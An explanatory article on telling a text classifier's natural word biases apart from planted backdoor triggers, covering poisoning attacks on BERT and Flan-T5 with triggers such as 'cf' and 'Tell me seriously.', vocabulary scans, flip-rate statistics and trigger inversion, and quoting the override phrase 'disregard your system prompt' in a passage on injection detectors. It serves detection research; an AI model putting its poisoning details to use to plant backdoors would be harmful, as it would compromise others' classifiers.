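# Telling a text classifier's natural biases from backdoor triggers by inspecting its top-ranked trigger words

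## Trigger words, flip rates and the ranked list a scan produces

A backdoor in a text classifier is a hidden rule that someone has trained into it, typically of the form "when this word appears, answer with that label". The classifier behaves normally on other texts, so an ordinary accuracy test misses the rule. A common way to look for a backdoor is to insert many words, one at a time, into texts with known labels and rank the words by how often they change the classifier's answer. The attacker's word should rank near the top, but so will some harmless words. For example, a film-review classifier trained on clean data will still react strongly to "awful" and "masterpiece". Someone therefore has to decide whether a high-ranking word is a backdoor trigger or a natural bias the model learned from its training data.

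### Labels, scores and the margin

A text classifier assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A developer fine-tunes BERT, or trains it further, on labelled examples of the task. A general-purpose language model can do the same job if the user appends an instruction ("What is the sentiment of the review?") and accepts only "positive" or "negative" as a reply. Either way, the model splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and then computes a probability for each label. The probabilities add up to 1, and the label with the highest one is the prediction.

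The margin is the model's score for its chosen label minus its score for the rival label. A review that gets 0.95 for negative and 0.05 for positive has a margin of 0.90. With scores of 0.55 and 0.45, the margin is 0.10, and a small change in the scores will flip the prediction. An inserted word can cut the margin from 0.90 to 0.10 without changing the predicted label, so measuring margins reveals effects that can't be seen from labels alone.

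Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, a method for finding backdoors in language models used as classifiers, score each candidate word by an average of this kind. With two labels it comes to:

M(w) = average over x of [ p(s | x + w) − p(t | x + w) ]

Here s is the source label, t is the target label, and w is the word that pushes texts from s towards t. The average is over clean texts x whose original label is s, and x + w is the text with w inserted. A low M means that w pushes strongly towards t. For a single text, the difference turns negative when the prediction flips.

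### How a backdoor gets in

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding texts that contain the trigger to the training data. In dirty-label poisoning those texts carry false labels, and in clean-label poisoning they carry correct ones. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* ("trojan" is another word for backdoor), did both to Flan-T5-small, a small language model, using a set of film-review sentences. In the dirty-label version they put the phrase "Tell me seriously." into 0.5% of the negative reviews and relabelled those reviews positive. The trained model classified every negative test review as positive when the phrase was present, but still classified about 91% of ordinary test sentences correctly. In the clean-label version they put the phrase into 5% of the positive reviews and left the labels alone. This took ten times the poisoning rate,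 and the model classified 99% of negative test reviews as positive when the phrase was present.

An attacker can also leave the victim's data alone and tamper with the pre-trained model that the victim will download. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, altered BERT's weights so that the backdoor survived the victim's fine-tuning. One of their test sentences calls a film "lifeless", and the poisoned model gave it a 0.10% chance of being positive. Adding the meaningless token "cf" before "lifeless" raised that chance to 100%.

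"cf" makes a convenient trigger because almost nobody writes it by accident, though a reader may well notice it. Common phrases are hard for readers to notice, but they also appear in ordinary text and activate the backdoor unintentionally, according to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors.

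An attacker must also poison more of the training set when the trigger is a common word. In *BFClass*, Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021) measured how much of a training set of film reviews must be poisoned before the trigger works at least 90% of the time, and found that this share rises almost linearly with the trigger word's frequency. The attack also depended on the word's position. With "director" as the trigger and 0.5% of the texts poisoned, it worked 99.56% of the time when the word always stood in the same place and 22.85% of the time when it stood in random places. Poisoning around 1% of the texts was enough to make up for the random placement. They concluded that the hardest triggers to defend against are words of middling frequency at random positions.

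### Flip rate and attack success rate

The flip rate of a word w, from source label s to target label t, is:

F(w) = (texts with label s that the model labels t once w is in them) ÷ (all texts with label s)

If inserting a word into 40 negative reviews makes the classifier label 36 of them positive, the word's flip rate from negative to positive is 90%. This rate applies only in that direction, and the same word may have no effect on positive reviews.

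The formula also counts texts that the model would have misclassified without the trigger. When Kurita and colleagues inserted their triggers into texts for unpoisoned classifiers, they measured flip rates of 4.2% for sentiment, 7.3% for toxic language and 0.4% for spam, and some of that is surely ordinary error. A careful scan first removes the texts that the model misclassifies without any insertion.

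Attack success rate is the same fraction, computed for the attacker's own trigger by someone who knows what the trigger is. If a published success rate is 100%, a scan would measure a flip rate of about 100% if it tried that exact word or phrase. *BFClass* puts the flip rate at roughly (1 − E) × A, where A is the attack success rate and E is the poisoned share of the training set from which the scan draws its texts. With E at 5% and A at 95%, this gives about 90%. The factor (1 − E) does not apply when the scan uses clean texts from outside the training set.

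Flip rates also roughly correspond to margins. If the model were almost certain of its answer every time, each text would contribute +1 or −1 to M, and M would equal 1 − 2F. An M of 0.24 would then correspond to a flip rate of 38%. Real scores are less extreme, so this is only a rough guide.

### The vocabulary scan

The simplest search tries every word the model knows.

1. Collect a few dozen clean texts for each label and keep the ones the model gets right.
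2. Take a word from the vocabulary and insert it into each text.
3. Run the model on the altered texts and count, for each pair of source and target label, how many predictions moved from one to the other.
4. Divide by the number of source texts to get the flip rate, and go on to the next word.
5. Sort the words by flip rate, with a separate list for each direction.

Scanning 30,000 words with 40 texts for each of two labels takes 2.4 million runs of the model. *BFClass* dismisses the scan as impractical for this reason. That seems too harsh for classifiers of BERT's size, because in the paper's timings the scan plus a data-cleaning step took 220 minutes on the largest of three datasets and little more than an hour on each of the others.

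Kurita and colleagues proposed the scan in 2020 as an example of a defence against their own attack. They also plotted each word's flip rate against its frequency in a large collection of books, because they reasoned that a trigger is likely to be a rare word with a strong tie to one label. For SST (sentences from film reviews) and OffensEval (offensive language), the planted tokens did form a cluster of rare words with flip rates far above those of other rare words.

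In the plot for Enron, a set of spam and ordinary emails, the triggers stood out less clearly from ordinary words because the attack only half worked. Only one version of the attack both had a real effect and left the spam filter accurate, and it got just 57.8% of spam through, even with thirty trigger words in each email. Kurita and colleagues used one trigger word per text for SST and three for OffensEval, because those texts are much shorter. They guess that the attack was weaker on Enron because spam is easy to recognize from its content, such as drugs and get-rich-quick schemes. Triggers also don't have to be rare words. In a separate test, they used five company names as triggers, including Nvidia and Airbnb, and reached a flip rate of 100%. A reviewer who found "Nvidia" at the top of a list could easily mistake it for an opinion the model had absorbed from its training data.

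A year later, *BFClass* tested the scan on a harder case. The attackers in its experiments planted five triggers at a time, all medium-frequency words such as "young", "wrong" and "director", so frequency no longer distinguished them from ordinary words. The scan tried each word on 100 random texts and flagged those with flip rates around 90%. It found every planted trigger but also flagged many other words. Precision, the share of flagged words that were triggers, was 5.6% on IMDb film reviews, 42.7% on SST-2 (a version of SST) and 31.9% on Yelp reviews. With five true triggers, 5.6% precision means about 84 false alarms on IMDb.

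Li and colleagues attribute the false alarms to shared word pieces. If the tokenizer splits "youngish" into "young" and "ish", then inserting "youngish" also inserts the trigger "young" and activates the backdoor. This surely happens sometimes, but they offer it as a conjecture. The same numbers would also fit if many of the extra words were natural triggers, which the model had learned from unpoisoned reviews. IMDb had the most false alarms and also about five times as much training text as the other two sets. More text brings more words with shared pieces and more words that the model strongly associates with one label, so the pattern doesn't favour either explanation. Scanning a clean model trained on the same reviews would have helped, because a clean model has no backdoor for shared word pieces to activate.

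### Neutral word lists, phrases and trigger inversion

One way to reduce false alarms is to leave innocent words that look suspicious out of the scan. Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, tried only 5,486 words that a sentiment lexicon lists as neutral, and kept a word as a candidate if it flipped 90% of their test sentences. Wang (2024), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models*, a course report on a closely similar set-up, tested a detector that inserts each candidate word into 40 positive and 40 negative sentences, checks for flips, and examines how the model's internal attention responds. Among 94 clean and 95 backdoored BERT models, it caught about 77 of the backdoored ones (a recall of 0.81) and flagged none of the clean ones (a precision of 1).

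The perfect precision deserves some suspicion. The attention check may have cleared models that a detector using flips alone would have flagged. More importantly, the experimenter chose only neutral words as triggers, so a detector could ignore the words most likely to cause false alarms. Real attackers don't have to limit themselves to neutral words.

Wang traces the misses to phrase triggers, which made up 40 of the 95 backdoors. A model that learned to react to three words together may barely react to any one of them, so no single insertion flips enough texts to stand out. Testing every phrase is infeasible, since 30,000 words make 27 trillion three-word sequences. Lyu and colleagues instead tested combinations of the five tokens that pushed hardest towards the wrong label. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* keeps the 20 best single tokens, extends each by another token, keeps the 20 best pairs,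 and extends those again. With an extra penalty on tokens that resemble typical target-label texts, this search recovered "Tell me seriously" among the top three phrases for two of the poisoned models. In the single-token lists it started from, "seriously" made the top five for all five poisoned models, but alongside "relief", "honest" and "thankfully", which nobody had planted.

Trigger inversion replaces the enumeration with optimization. An optimizer works by small adjustments, but a word can't be changed slightly into another word, so the method starts from a blend of all words. In DBS, one such method described by Reese and colleagues, the blend is a list of weights that add up to 1, with one weight for each of the 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary. DBS inserts the blend into clean texts, measures how far the predictions move towards the target label, and adjusts the weights to move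 them further. A temperature setting controls how evenly the weight may spread, and DBS changes it during the search so that the weight gradually settles on a single token. (PICCOLO uses a similar blend and T-Miner trains a text generator to propose candidates, and both then examine the model's internals.) Inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competitions. But it optimizes for pushing predictions towards the target label, and a natural trigger does that as well as a planted one.

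### How much of a flip rate is luck

A flip rate F from a few dozen texts is an estimate. Its standard error is √(F(1 − F)/n), where n is the number of texts. For 36 flips in 40 texts, that is √(0.9 × 0.1/40), or about 4.7 points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, which gives 90% plus or minus about 9 points. This approximation is less reliable so close to 100%, where Wilson's interval is more accurate and runs from 77% to 96%. With 100 texts and the same flip rate, the approximate range narrows to about 6 points either way.

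A scan makes this worse because it selects the words with the highest observed flip rates. Suppose each of 30,000 words had a true flip rate of 5%, so that there was nothing worth finding. On 40 texts, about 21 of those words would by chance show a flip rate of 20% or more, and they would appear at the top of the list as if they were real findings. But a word with a true flip rate of 50% has less than one chance in ten million of flipping 36 or more of the 40 texts (90%). At a true rate of 75% the chance is about 1.6%, so if a model had 500 such words, about eight would show a flip rate of 90% or above. An observed flip rate of 90% is therefore good evidence that a word is a strong trigger, but poor evidence that it is stronger than the words a few places below it.

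The scan also tests every word on the same 40 texts. If several of those are borderline cases, many words will flip them, and flip rates will rise across the whole list. Retesting the top few dozen words on texts not used in the scan addresses both problems and takes little compute. With 200 new texts, a flip rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and words that ranked high only by luck will score lower.

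### Planted or learned

More texts will not settle where a word's power comes from. *CSO-LLM* contains a clean demonstration. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5-small twice on IMDb reviews, once on clean data and once with 0.5% dirty-label poisoning towards "positive", again with the phrase "Tell me seriously." They then ranked about 30,000 single tokens by M. These are the tokens that pushed negative reviews hardest towards "positive":

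| Rank | Clean model | M | Poisoned model | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | loves | 0.306 | Effective | 0.241 |
| 2 | begeistert | 0.327 | eficient | 0.362 |
| 3 | masterpiece | 0.355 | adept | 0.371 |
| 4 | rivet | 0.366 | Handy | 0.405 |
| 5 | Delicious | 0.367 | MUST | 0.422 |
| 830 | | | seriously | 0.798 |

The German word "begeistert" means "enthusiastic". The whole phrase made the model classify every negative test review as positive, but its most telling word ranks 830th by itself. The words above it in the table are all ones you would expect a film-review model to treat as positive. For the negative label, the poisoned model's list starts with "bland", "idiot" and "insult". Its top word has a stronger effect than "Effective" does, although the attacker planted nothing there, so choosing the target label by the strongest word would give the wrong answer.

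The TrojAI programme ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout, often because a detector had picked up a model's ordinary mistakes. A reviewer with a ranked list knows which words change the model's predictions and roughly how much, but not whether somebody planted the top word or the model learned it from clean data.

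## Why a classifier trained on clean data has trigger words

Single words can sway a classifier's predictions even if nobody has tampered with it. Training adjusts a model until it makes few mistakes on the training texts, and any word that occurs more often under one label than another helps with this. "Awful" occurs mostly in negative reviews, so a model that treats it as evidence for "negative" will usually be right. The model can also learn to rely on words that have nothing to do with a film's quality, if they occur more often under one label.

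### From word counts to a flipped prediction

Naive Bayes, one of the oldest text classifiers, shows the mechanism without a neural network. It starts from the ratio of negative to positive texts in the training data and multiplies it by one factor for each word in the text:

odds of "negative" = (negative texts ÷ positive texts) × f(w₁) × f(w₂) × …

f(w) = (rate of w in negative texts) ÷ (rate of w in positive texts)

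Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of negative and positive reviews of similar length, and a word occurs 260 times in the negative reviews and 140 times in the positive ones. Its factor f is 260/140, or about 1.86.

If the model considers a review 60% likely to be positive, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Inserting the word divides those odds by 1.86, which lowers them to 0.81 to 1. The probability of "positive" falls to 45%, and the prediction flips. A review at 95% has odds of 19 to 1, and the same word lowers its probability only to 91%. The margin shrinks from 0.90 to 0.82, but the label stays the same. A word would have to divide the odds by more than 19 to flip that review.

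The factor doesn't depend on the rest of the text, so one word can flip many different texts. When several words are inserted, their factors multiply. Three words with a factor of 1.86 each have a combined factor of 6.4, enough to flip any review that the model rates up to 86% likely to be positive.

Fine-tuning a neural network adjusts its weights to bring its predictions closer to the correct labels, so it pushes a word that occurs mostly in negative reviews towards "negative" more often than towards "positive". The network can also learn that "not awful" means something different from "awful", so a word's effect varies with its context. But training does little to make the network use context when the word alone already leads to the right answer.

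Poisoning exploits the same mechanism, but the attacker deliberately creates the kind of correlation that ordinary data already contain. A planted phrase such as "Tell me seriously." always comes with the target label, so it becomes near-perfect evidence for that label.

### When an uneven count is more than chance

Even a word with no connection to the labels will rarely split exactly in half. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard test to decide whether a split is too uneven to be luck:

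z = (p̂ − p₀) ÷ √(p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences under the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the label. With two equally common labels, p₀ is 0.5. For the word above, p̂ is 260/400 = 0.65 and the denominator is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, so z = 0.15/0.025 = 6. A word unrelated to the label would reach 6 about once in a billion times.

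Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs. The model reads a first sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so at a 1% significance level about 280 would pass by chance. To prevent this, they divided the 1% by the number of words (the Bonferroni correction), which raises the required z to about 5. A very large number of words still passed.

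A high z doesn't make a word a strong trigger, as some invented counts for balanced data show:

| Occurrences | Under "negative" | Share | z | Factor f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 11 | 79% | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 19 | 95% | 4.0 | 19 |
| 400 | 260 | 65% | 6.0 | 1.9 |
| 1,600 | 1,040 | 65% | 12.0 | 1.9 |
| 40,000 | 20,600 | 51.5% | 6.0 | 1.06 |

z measures how certain it is that the correlation is real, while f measures how hard the word pushes. The word with 20 occurrences pushes hardest and fails the test. The word with 40,000 occurrences passes, although inserting it would hardly move a prediction.

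Rare words can also become triggers by chance. A word that occurs 14 times and has no connection to either label has about a 6% chance of appearing 11 or more times under the same label. Among 1,000 such words, about 57 would look at least as one-sided as the one in the table. Practical classifiers reduce this effect, for example by adding a constant to every count, but don't eliminate it. A reviewer who looks up a suspicious rare word in the training data may therefore find a few harmless texts that mostly have the same label.

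Very common words can have a high z even when their correlation with a label is weak. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest z for "neutral", and "there" has the highest for "entailment". To test whether models learn such weak correlations, Gardner and colleagues gave single words, with no other text, to a version of ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT) fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The label's average probability was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The difference was only 2.2 points with a different model and RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size.

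Gardner and colleagues concede that single-word inputs are very unnatural and that the model may treat the same words differently in context. Their experiment shows that the model has learned the correlations, but not how many full-sentence predictions those words would flip.

### Evidence, accidents and uneven labels

Some trigger words, such as "awful", are real evidence for their label, and a sentiment classifier that ignored them would perform worse. But Gardner and colleagues argue that even "amazing" is a spurious cue. A competent reader knows that the word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so in their view no single word should indicate the label by itself. They accept that using such words is sensible if the aim is just to classify reviews accurately. Either way, a strong reaction to "awful" or "amazing" is weak evidence of a backdoor.

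Other trigger words come from accidents in how people collected or labelled the data. Gardner and colleagues model this as selective rejection. Suppose the labels are balanced and the word is truly uninformative, but a collector who finds it in a positive text discards that text with probability r and draws another. The share of the word's occurrences under "negative" then becomes 1/(2 − r). A share of 65%, as in the example, corresponds to an r of 0.46. They claim only that many biases have the same effect on the data, not that collectors really work like this.

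The formula doesn't contain the size of the dataset, so collecting more texts in the same way leaves the share at 65% and doesn't protect against accidental trigger words. It only makes the correlation more certain, which is why z doubles from 6 to 12 in the table when the occurrences rise from 400 to 1,600.

Uneven label frequencies are a separate cause because they affect every text, not just those with a particular word. If 80% of the training reviews are positive, naive Bayes starts each review at odds of 4 to 1 for "positive". Negative reviews then have smaller margins, so even a mildly positive word can flip them. The imbalance also distorts the counts. A neutral word that occurs 400 times will appear in positive reviews about 320 times, which gives a z of 12 if p₀ is 0.5, but 0 with the correct p₀ of 0.8.

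### How annotators gave SNLI its trigger words

SNLI shows how trigger words can arise by accident. Its makers showed crowd workers an image caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% right, although the task should be close to impossible without the premise and always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it got 52% to 54% right, against a baseline of about 35%.

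The clues came largely from shortcuts the workers took. A quick way to contradict a caption is to deny it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became signs of contradiction. So did "sleeping", because it contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because many of the pictures show dogs. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for "dog" or "outdoors" for "beach". For neutral sentences, they added plausible but unstated details, often with words like "tall", "sad" or "because".

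Gururangan and colleagues trace some of this to the instructions. The example given to the workers paired a premise about two dogs running through a field with an entailed hypothesis that used both "animals" and "outdoors", which probably suggested those substitutions. A correlation that looks odd in a ranked list can therefore have an innocent explanation that only someone who has read the annotation guidelines would find.

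None of the five words most closely tied to contradiction appears in more than 3.2% of the contradicting hypotheses. The hypothesis-only classifier's 67% accuracy therefore comes from many small clues rather than a few dominant words. More capable models also relied on these clues. The Decomposable Attention model scored 84.7% on the full test set, but 92.4% on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 69.4% on the rest. The pairs in the second group may also be harder for other reasons, so the gap may somewhat overstate the role of word clues.

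Word-label correlations are difficult to remove after a dataset has been collected. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting all contradictions that contain "no" would leave the word mostly under the other two labels, which creates a new correlation. Gardner and colleagues found that the correlations in IMDb reviews looked much the same after people had edited the reviews by hand to reverse their sentiment. This makes sense, because someone who changes "a great film" to "an awful film" and changes the label leaves "awful" under "negative". Filtering SNLI to keep only the examples that an earlier method had classed as ambiguous worked better, removing many of the correlations but not all.

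### Searching clean models for triggers

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, connected these correlations to trigger words by running what is in effect trigger inversion on clean models. Their search first puts a placeholder such as "the" in front of every text in a batch. It then uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement would push the predictions furthest towards the target label, swaps that word in, and repeats.

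Wallace and colleagues placed a single word in front of SNLI hypotheses. The word "nobody" made the Decomposable Attention model classify 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions. They then ranked all SNLI words by their pointwise mutual information with each label, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would by chance. "Nobody" ranked first for contradiction, and most of the other triggers ranked near the top for their target labels.

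They also tested the link in the opposite direction, by picking words from the data without searching the model. Placing "no", "tv" or "naked" in front of entailment hypotheses reduced the same model's accuracy on them from 89% to between 1% and 4%. This is strong evidence that word counts can predict trigger words, but the match is imperfect. "Conspicuous" and "environments" were among the triggers for entailment, although they ranked only at the 22nd and 31st percentiles for that label.

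No word flipped many examples to entailment. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models rely on words shared by the two sentences to predict entailment, and inserting the same word everywhere can't increase the overlap in every pair.

For film reviews, the search excluded sentiment words because "amazing" would have been a trivial answer. It returned "zoning tapping fiennes" as a trigger for "negative", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, which means a flip rate of 71%. For "positive", it found "comedy comedy blutarsky", with a flip rate of 76%. In an attack on a model that processes words letter by letter, the four-character string "u^{b" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%.

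These results make a reviewer's job harder, because "zoning tapping fiennes" and "u^{b" look just as artificial as the planted token "cf". The words in "zoning tapping fiennes" are also rare. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that they occur 14 times on average in the SST reviews, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary texts. At such low counts, chance imbalances like those described above could explain part of their effect, although nobody seems to have checked this for these three words. The letter strings probably work for a different reason, because the model is unlikely to have seen them during training.

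Song and colleagues used a text generator to search for triggers that read more like normal English, and excluded sentiment words. One phrase they found, "combined energy efficiency", reduced a clean model's accuracy on negative SST reviews from 82.57% to 19.96%. The phrase is fluent and has no obvious connection to films, so a reviewer would suspect an attacker of planting it.

Counting words can be enough to find a weaker trigger. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, a small project paper, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) took three of the most frequent words under each SST label, after removing general words such as "film". "Bad, much, characters" reduced accuracy on positive texts from 91% to 38%, and "good, funny, comedy" reduced it on negative texts from 89% to 44%. But "bad bad bad" worked just as well as "bad, much, characters", so the contribution of "much" and "characters"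 is unclear.

### Natural backdoors in downloaded models

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for triggers in models that people download and use. They say a model has a natural backdoor if it went through standard training on clean data, yet one fixed change to any input makes the model assign that input to a different class while a person would still assign it to the original one.

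Their formal definition of a backdoor vulnerability has four conditions, and it covers planted and natural ones alike:

- The model is accurate on ordinary inputs.
- The change makes the model predict the target label.
- The same change works on most inputs with the source label.
- The change doesn't alter how a person would classify the input.

The last condition would rule out some words in a ranked list, since adding "awful" to a lukewarm review may well change a reader's verdict. But a program can't ask a human reader about every candidate, so in practice Tao and colleagues replace this condition with a limit on the size of the change, which for inserted text means the number of words.

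In one study, all 14 text classifiers downloaded from a popular GitHub repository had a trigger of at most ten words with a flip rate above 80%. Five of the models classified IMDb reviews, five classified Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and four sorted AG News stories into four classes. Two trigger inversion methods, PICCOLO and DBS, generated the triggers from 40 to 80 texts per model, and the flip rates were measured on the full test sets.

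In Tao and colleagues' best-known example, the single word "tomatoes" makes the classifier label a glowing review negative. They report that it flips 90% of the test texts in both IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes, presumably meaning 90% of the positive ones, because the word pushes predictions from positive to negative. Their example in the other direction needed three words of ordinary praise, "compelling refreshing refreshing".

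"Tomatoes" isn't a sentiment word. It probably comes from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, which reviewers may mention mostly when they are complaining about a film, but this is a guess. Counting how often the word appears under each label in the training data would test it.

Single-word triggers this strong were unusual. PICCOLO found one other clear case, an ALBERT model for IMDb on which one word had a flip rate of 84.78%. Three of the Rotten Tomatoes models needed four words to exceed a flip rate of 94%, and the AG News models needed between two and six to exceed 90%. DBS always used ten words, so its flip rates of over 80% on reviews and over 92% on news are less impressive.

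Tao and colleagues assumed that nobody had tampered with the downloaded models. That seems reasonable for a popular repository, and tampering would explain the results only if an attacker had planted triggers in all 14 models. A 90% flip rate from one word therefore doesn't prove an attack. A word with a natural origin can still do harm, because anyone with a copy of the model and a few sample texts can search for it and use it.

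### How much of this comes from the data

Tao and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors come mainly from the composition of the dataset. They tested this directly only on images, using CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They built triggers on three classifiers and tried them on others with different architectures but the same training data. Most of the triggers still succeeded more than 70% of the time, and the weakest flipped about half the images on three of the models. Random guessing would pick the target class 10% of the time.

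They then varied the other possible causes, model architecture and training settings. Triggers worked better on models from the architecture family they came from, though some also worked well outside it. Retraining one model with a smaller batch size, the number of examples it processes at each step, reduced the triggers' success rates by around 20 percentage points but left them at roughly 50% or more. Most other training settings made less difference.

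This shows that natural backdoors don't depend much on one architecture or training recipe. It is weaker evidence that the dataset causes them, because none of the tests changed only the dataset. All the models also learned the same task, so something about image classification in general could produce the same pattern.

For text, the best evidence on this point comes from Song and colleagues, who varied the architecture and the dataset separately. Triggers built on an LSTM, an older type of neural network, reduced the accuracy of a BERT classifier trained on the same SST reviews by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. When they kept the architecture and switched the dataset, triggers from SST lowered the IMDb model's accuracy by 18 to 29 points, and triggers from IMDb lowered the SST model's by 30 to 34.

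A natural trigger keeps part of its power when either the architecture or the dataset changes. Both datasets are English film reviews, however, and probably share many patterns of word use. Together with the word rankings of Wallace and colleagues, this transfer makes a good case that much of the effect comes from the training texts. Since some of the power is lost with each change, quirks of the individual model may also contribute.

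### Where the bias does harm without an attacker

Some natural triggers cause errors in ordinary use. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier that Google had built to recognize toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave harmless statements such as "I am a gay man" unreasonably high toxicity scores. Dixon and colleagues attribute this to the disproportionate representation of identity terms in the training data. Abusive commenters often use "gay" as an insult, so the classifier had learned to treat the word as a sign of abuse. A vocabulary scan of such a model would correctly list "gay" as a trigger word for "toxic", although nobody had planted a backdoor.

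Prompt-injection detectors have a similar weakness. They are classifiers that flag text containing hidden instructions meant to override those a language model gets from its user or developer. Attacks often contain words like "ignore" and "instructions", but so do many innocent requests. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) warns that a detector tested only on attacks and ordinary text can look strong even though it blocks harmless prompts that contain such words.

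*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test set of harmless sentences that contain trigger words. To find these words, the paper compared word frequencies in a collection of attacks and a collection of harmless prompts, picked out words that were much more common in the attacks, and removed irrelevant ones. Language models then wrote the sentences, 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. Any sentence that a detector flags is a false alarm.

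*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results for several safety filters, which look for harmful content in general, not only injections. Granite flagged 2 of 113 sentences (1.77%) when they contained one trigger word and 12 of 113 (10.62%) when they contained three, an increase large enough to take seriously. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.54%. WildGuard's rose from 0.88% to 2.65%, a difference of two sentences. ShieldGemma and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard flagged none.

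One of the detectors in *PIDS-Bench* (2026) is a linear classifier, which gives each word or phrase a fixed weight that anyone can read. The researchers took the terms with the highest weights for "injection" and searched for similar ones in 872 harmless but difficult prompts from outside sources. Terms for overriding instructions appeared in 22.7% of these prompts, and terms that refer to systems, tools or context appeared in 39.2%. A request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky got an injection probability of 0.717, and a request for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks got 0.850.

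The two neural detectors in the same comparison also flagged too many harmless prompts. They have no list of word weights to read, so finding their trigger words requires a vocabulary scan.

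## What unequal flip rates between labels show

A vocabulary scan gives a separate ranked list for each direction, and the two lists often look very different. For example, dozens of words might flip positive reviews to negative, while hardly any flip negative reviews to positive. Clean models also produce this imbalance, so it doesn't by itself show that a model has a backdoor, even though a backdoor also pushes texts towards one label.

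Comparing flip rates in the two directions across many ordinary words shows which label's texts are easier to flip. A reviewer can then compare a suspicious word's flip rate with the flip rates of ordinary words in the same direction. Comparing the two directions for a single word reveals almost nothing about whether it is a natural bias or a backdoor trigger.

### One word pushes one way

A word typical of negative reviews brings a positive review closer to flipping, but it makes the model more certain about a review it already rates as negative. This is always true in naive Bayes and usually true in neural networks.

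Arockiaraj and colleagues found that putting "spaghetti" in front of the hypothesis lowered a clean SNLI model's accuracy on entailments from 91% to 20% and raised its accuracy on contradictions from 80% to 90%. Presumably few of the pictures show spaghetti, so a sentence that mentions it is usually false. Adding "because", which annotators often used in neutral hypotheses, raised accuracy on neutral pairs from 88% to 96% and lowered it on contradictions from 80% to 70%.

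Planted triggers are one-sided too, because poisoning ties them to a single target label. If that label is positive, a positive review stays positive when someone adds the trigger "Tell me seriously." to it. We should therefore expect one-sided flips from both natural biases and planted triggers. A word that flipped many texts in both directions would be more unusual, since a constant push toward one label can't do that. An attacker could have trained the model to swap its labels when the word appears, although a negation such as "not" might also flip texts both ways if it landed in the right place.

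### Why one direction can be easier

Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, so directions are easier to compare if we measure the margin in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the chosen label. Odds of 4.5 to 1 give a margin of about 1.5, and odds of 55 to 1 give a margin of about 4. A word that multiplies the rival label's odds by f lowers the margin by ln f, which we'll call the word's push. A text flips when the word's push is larger than the text's margin.

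If the margins of texts with label s follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a word with push d has this flip rate:

F = Φ((d − μ) ÷ σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations.

Suppose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 1.5 for texts with label A and 4 for texts with label B. A word that shifts the margin by 2 towards B flips Φ(0.5) = 69% of the A texts, while an equally strong word that shifts it towards A flips only Φ(−2) = 2% of the B texts.

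| Push | Factor on the odds | Flip rate from A to B | Flip rate from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 31% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 69% | 2% |
| 4 | 55 | 99% | 50% |
| 6 | 403 | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The row for a push of 0 gives the model's error rate before anyone inserts a word. A scan that drops those misclassified texts would measure 67% instead of 69% for a push of 2.

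A planted trigger with a push of 8 flips nearly all texts in either direction, so the imbalance is visible only among words of low or middling strength. To find out which direction is easier, a reviewer would need to compare those words rather than the ones at the top of the two lists.

The unequal margins could mean that the model leans towards B. A lean of 1.25 would produce them if texts of both labels otherwise had an average margin of 2.75. Such a lean multiplies the odds of B by 3.5, which naive Bayes would learn from training data in which 78% of the texts have label B. But B texts may instead contain stronger evidence, for instance if disappointed reviewers write more bluntly than satisfied ones. Both explanations predict the same flip rates.

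### The easy direction and the resistant one

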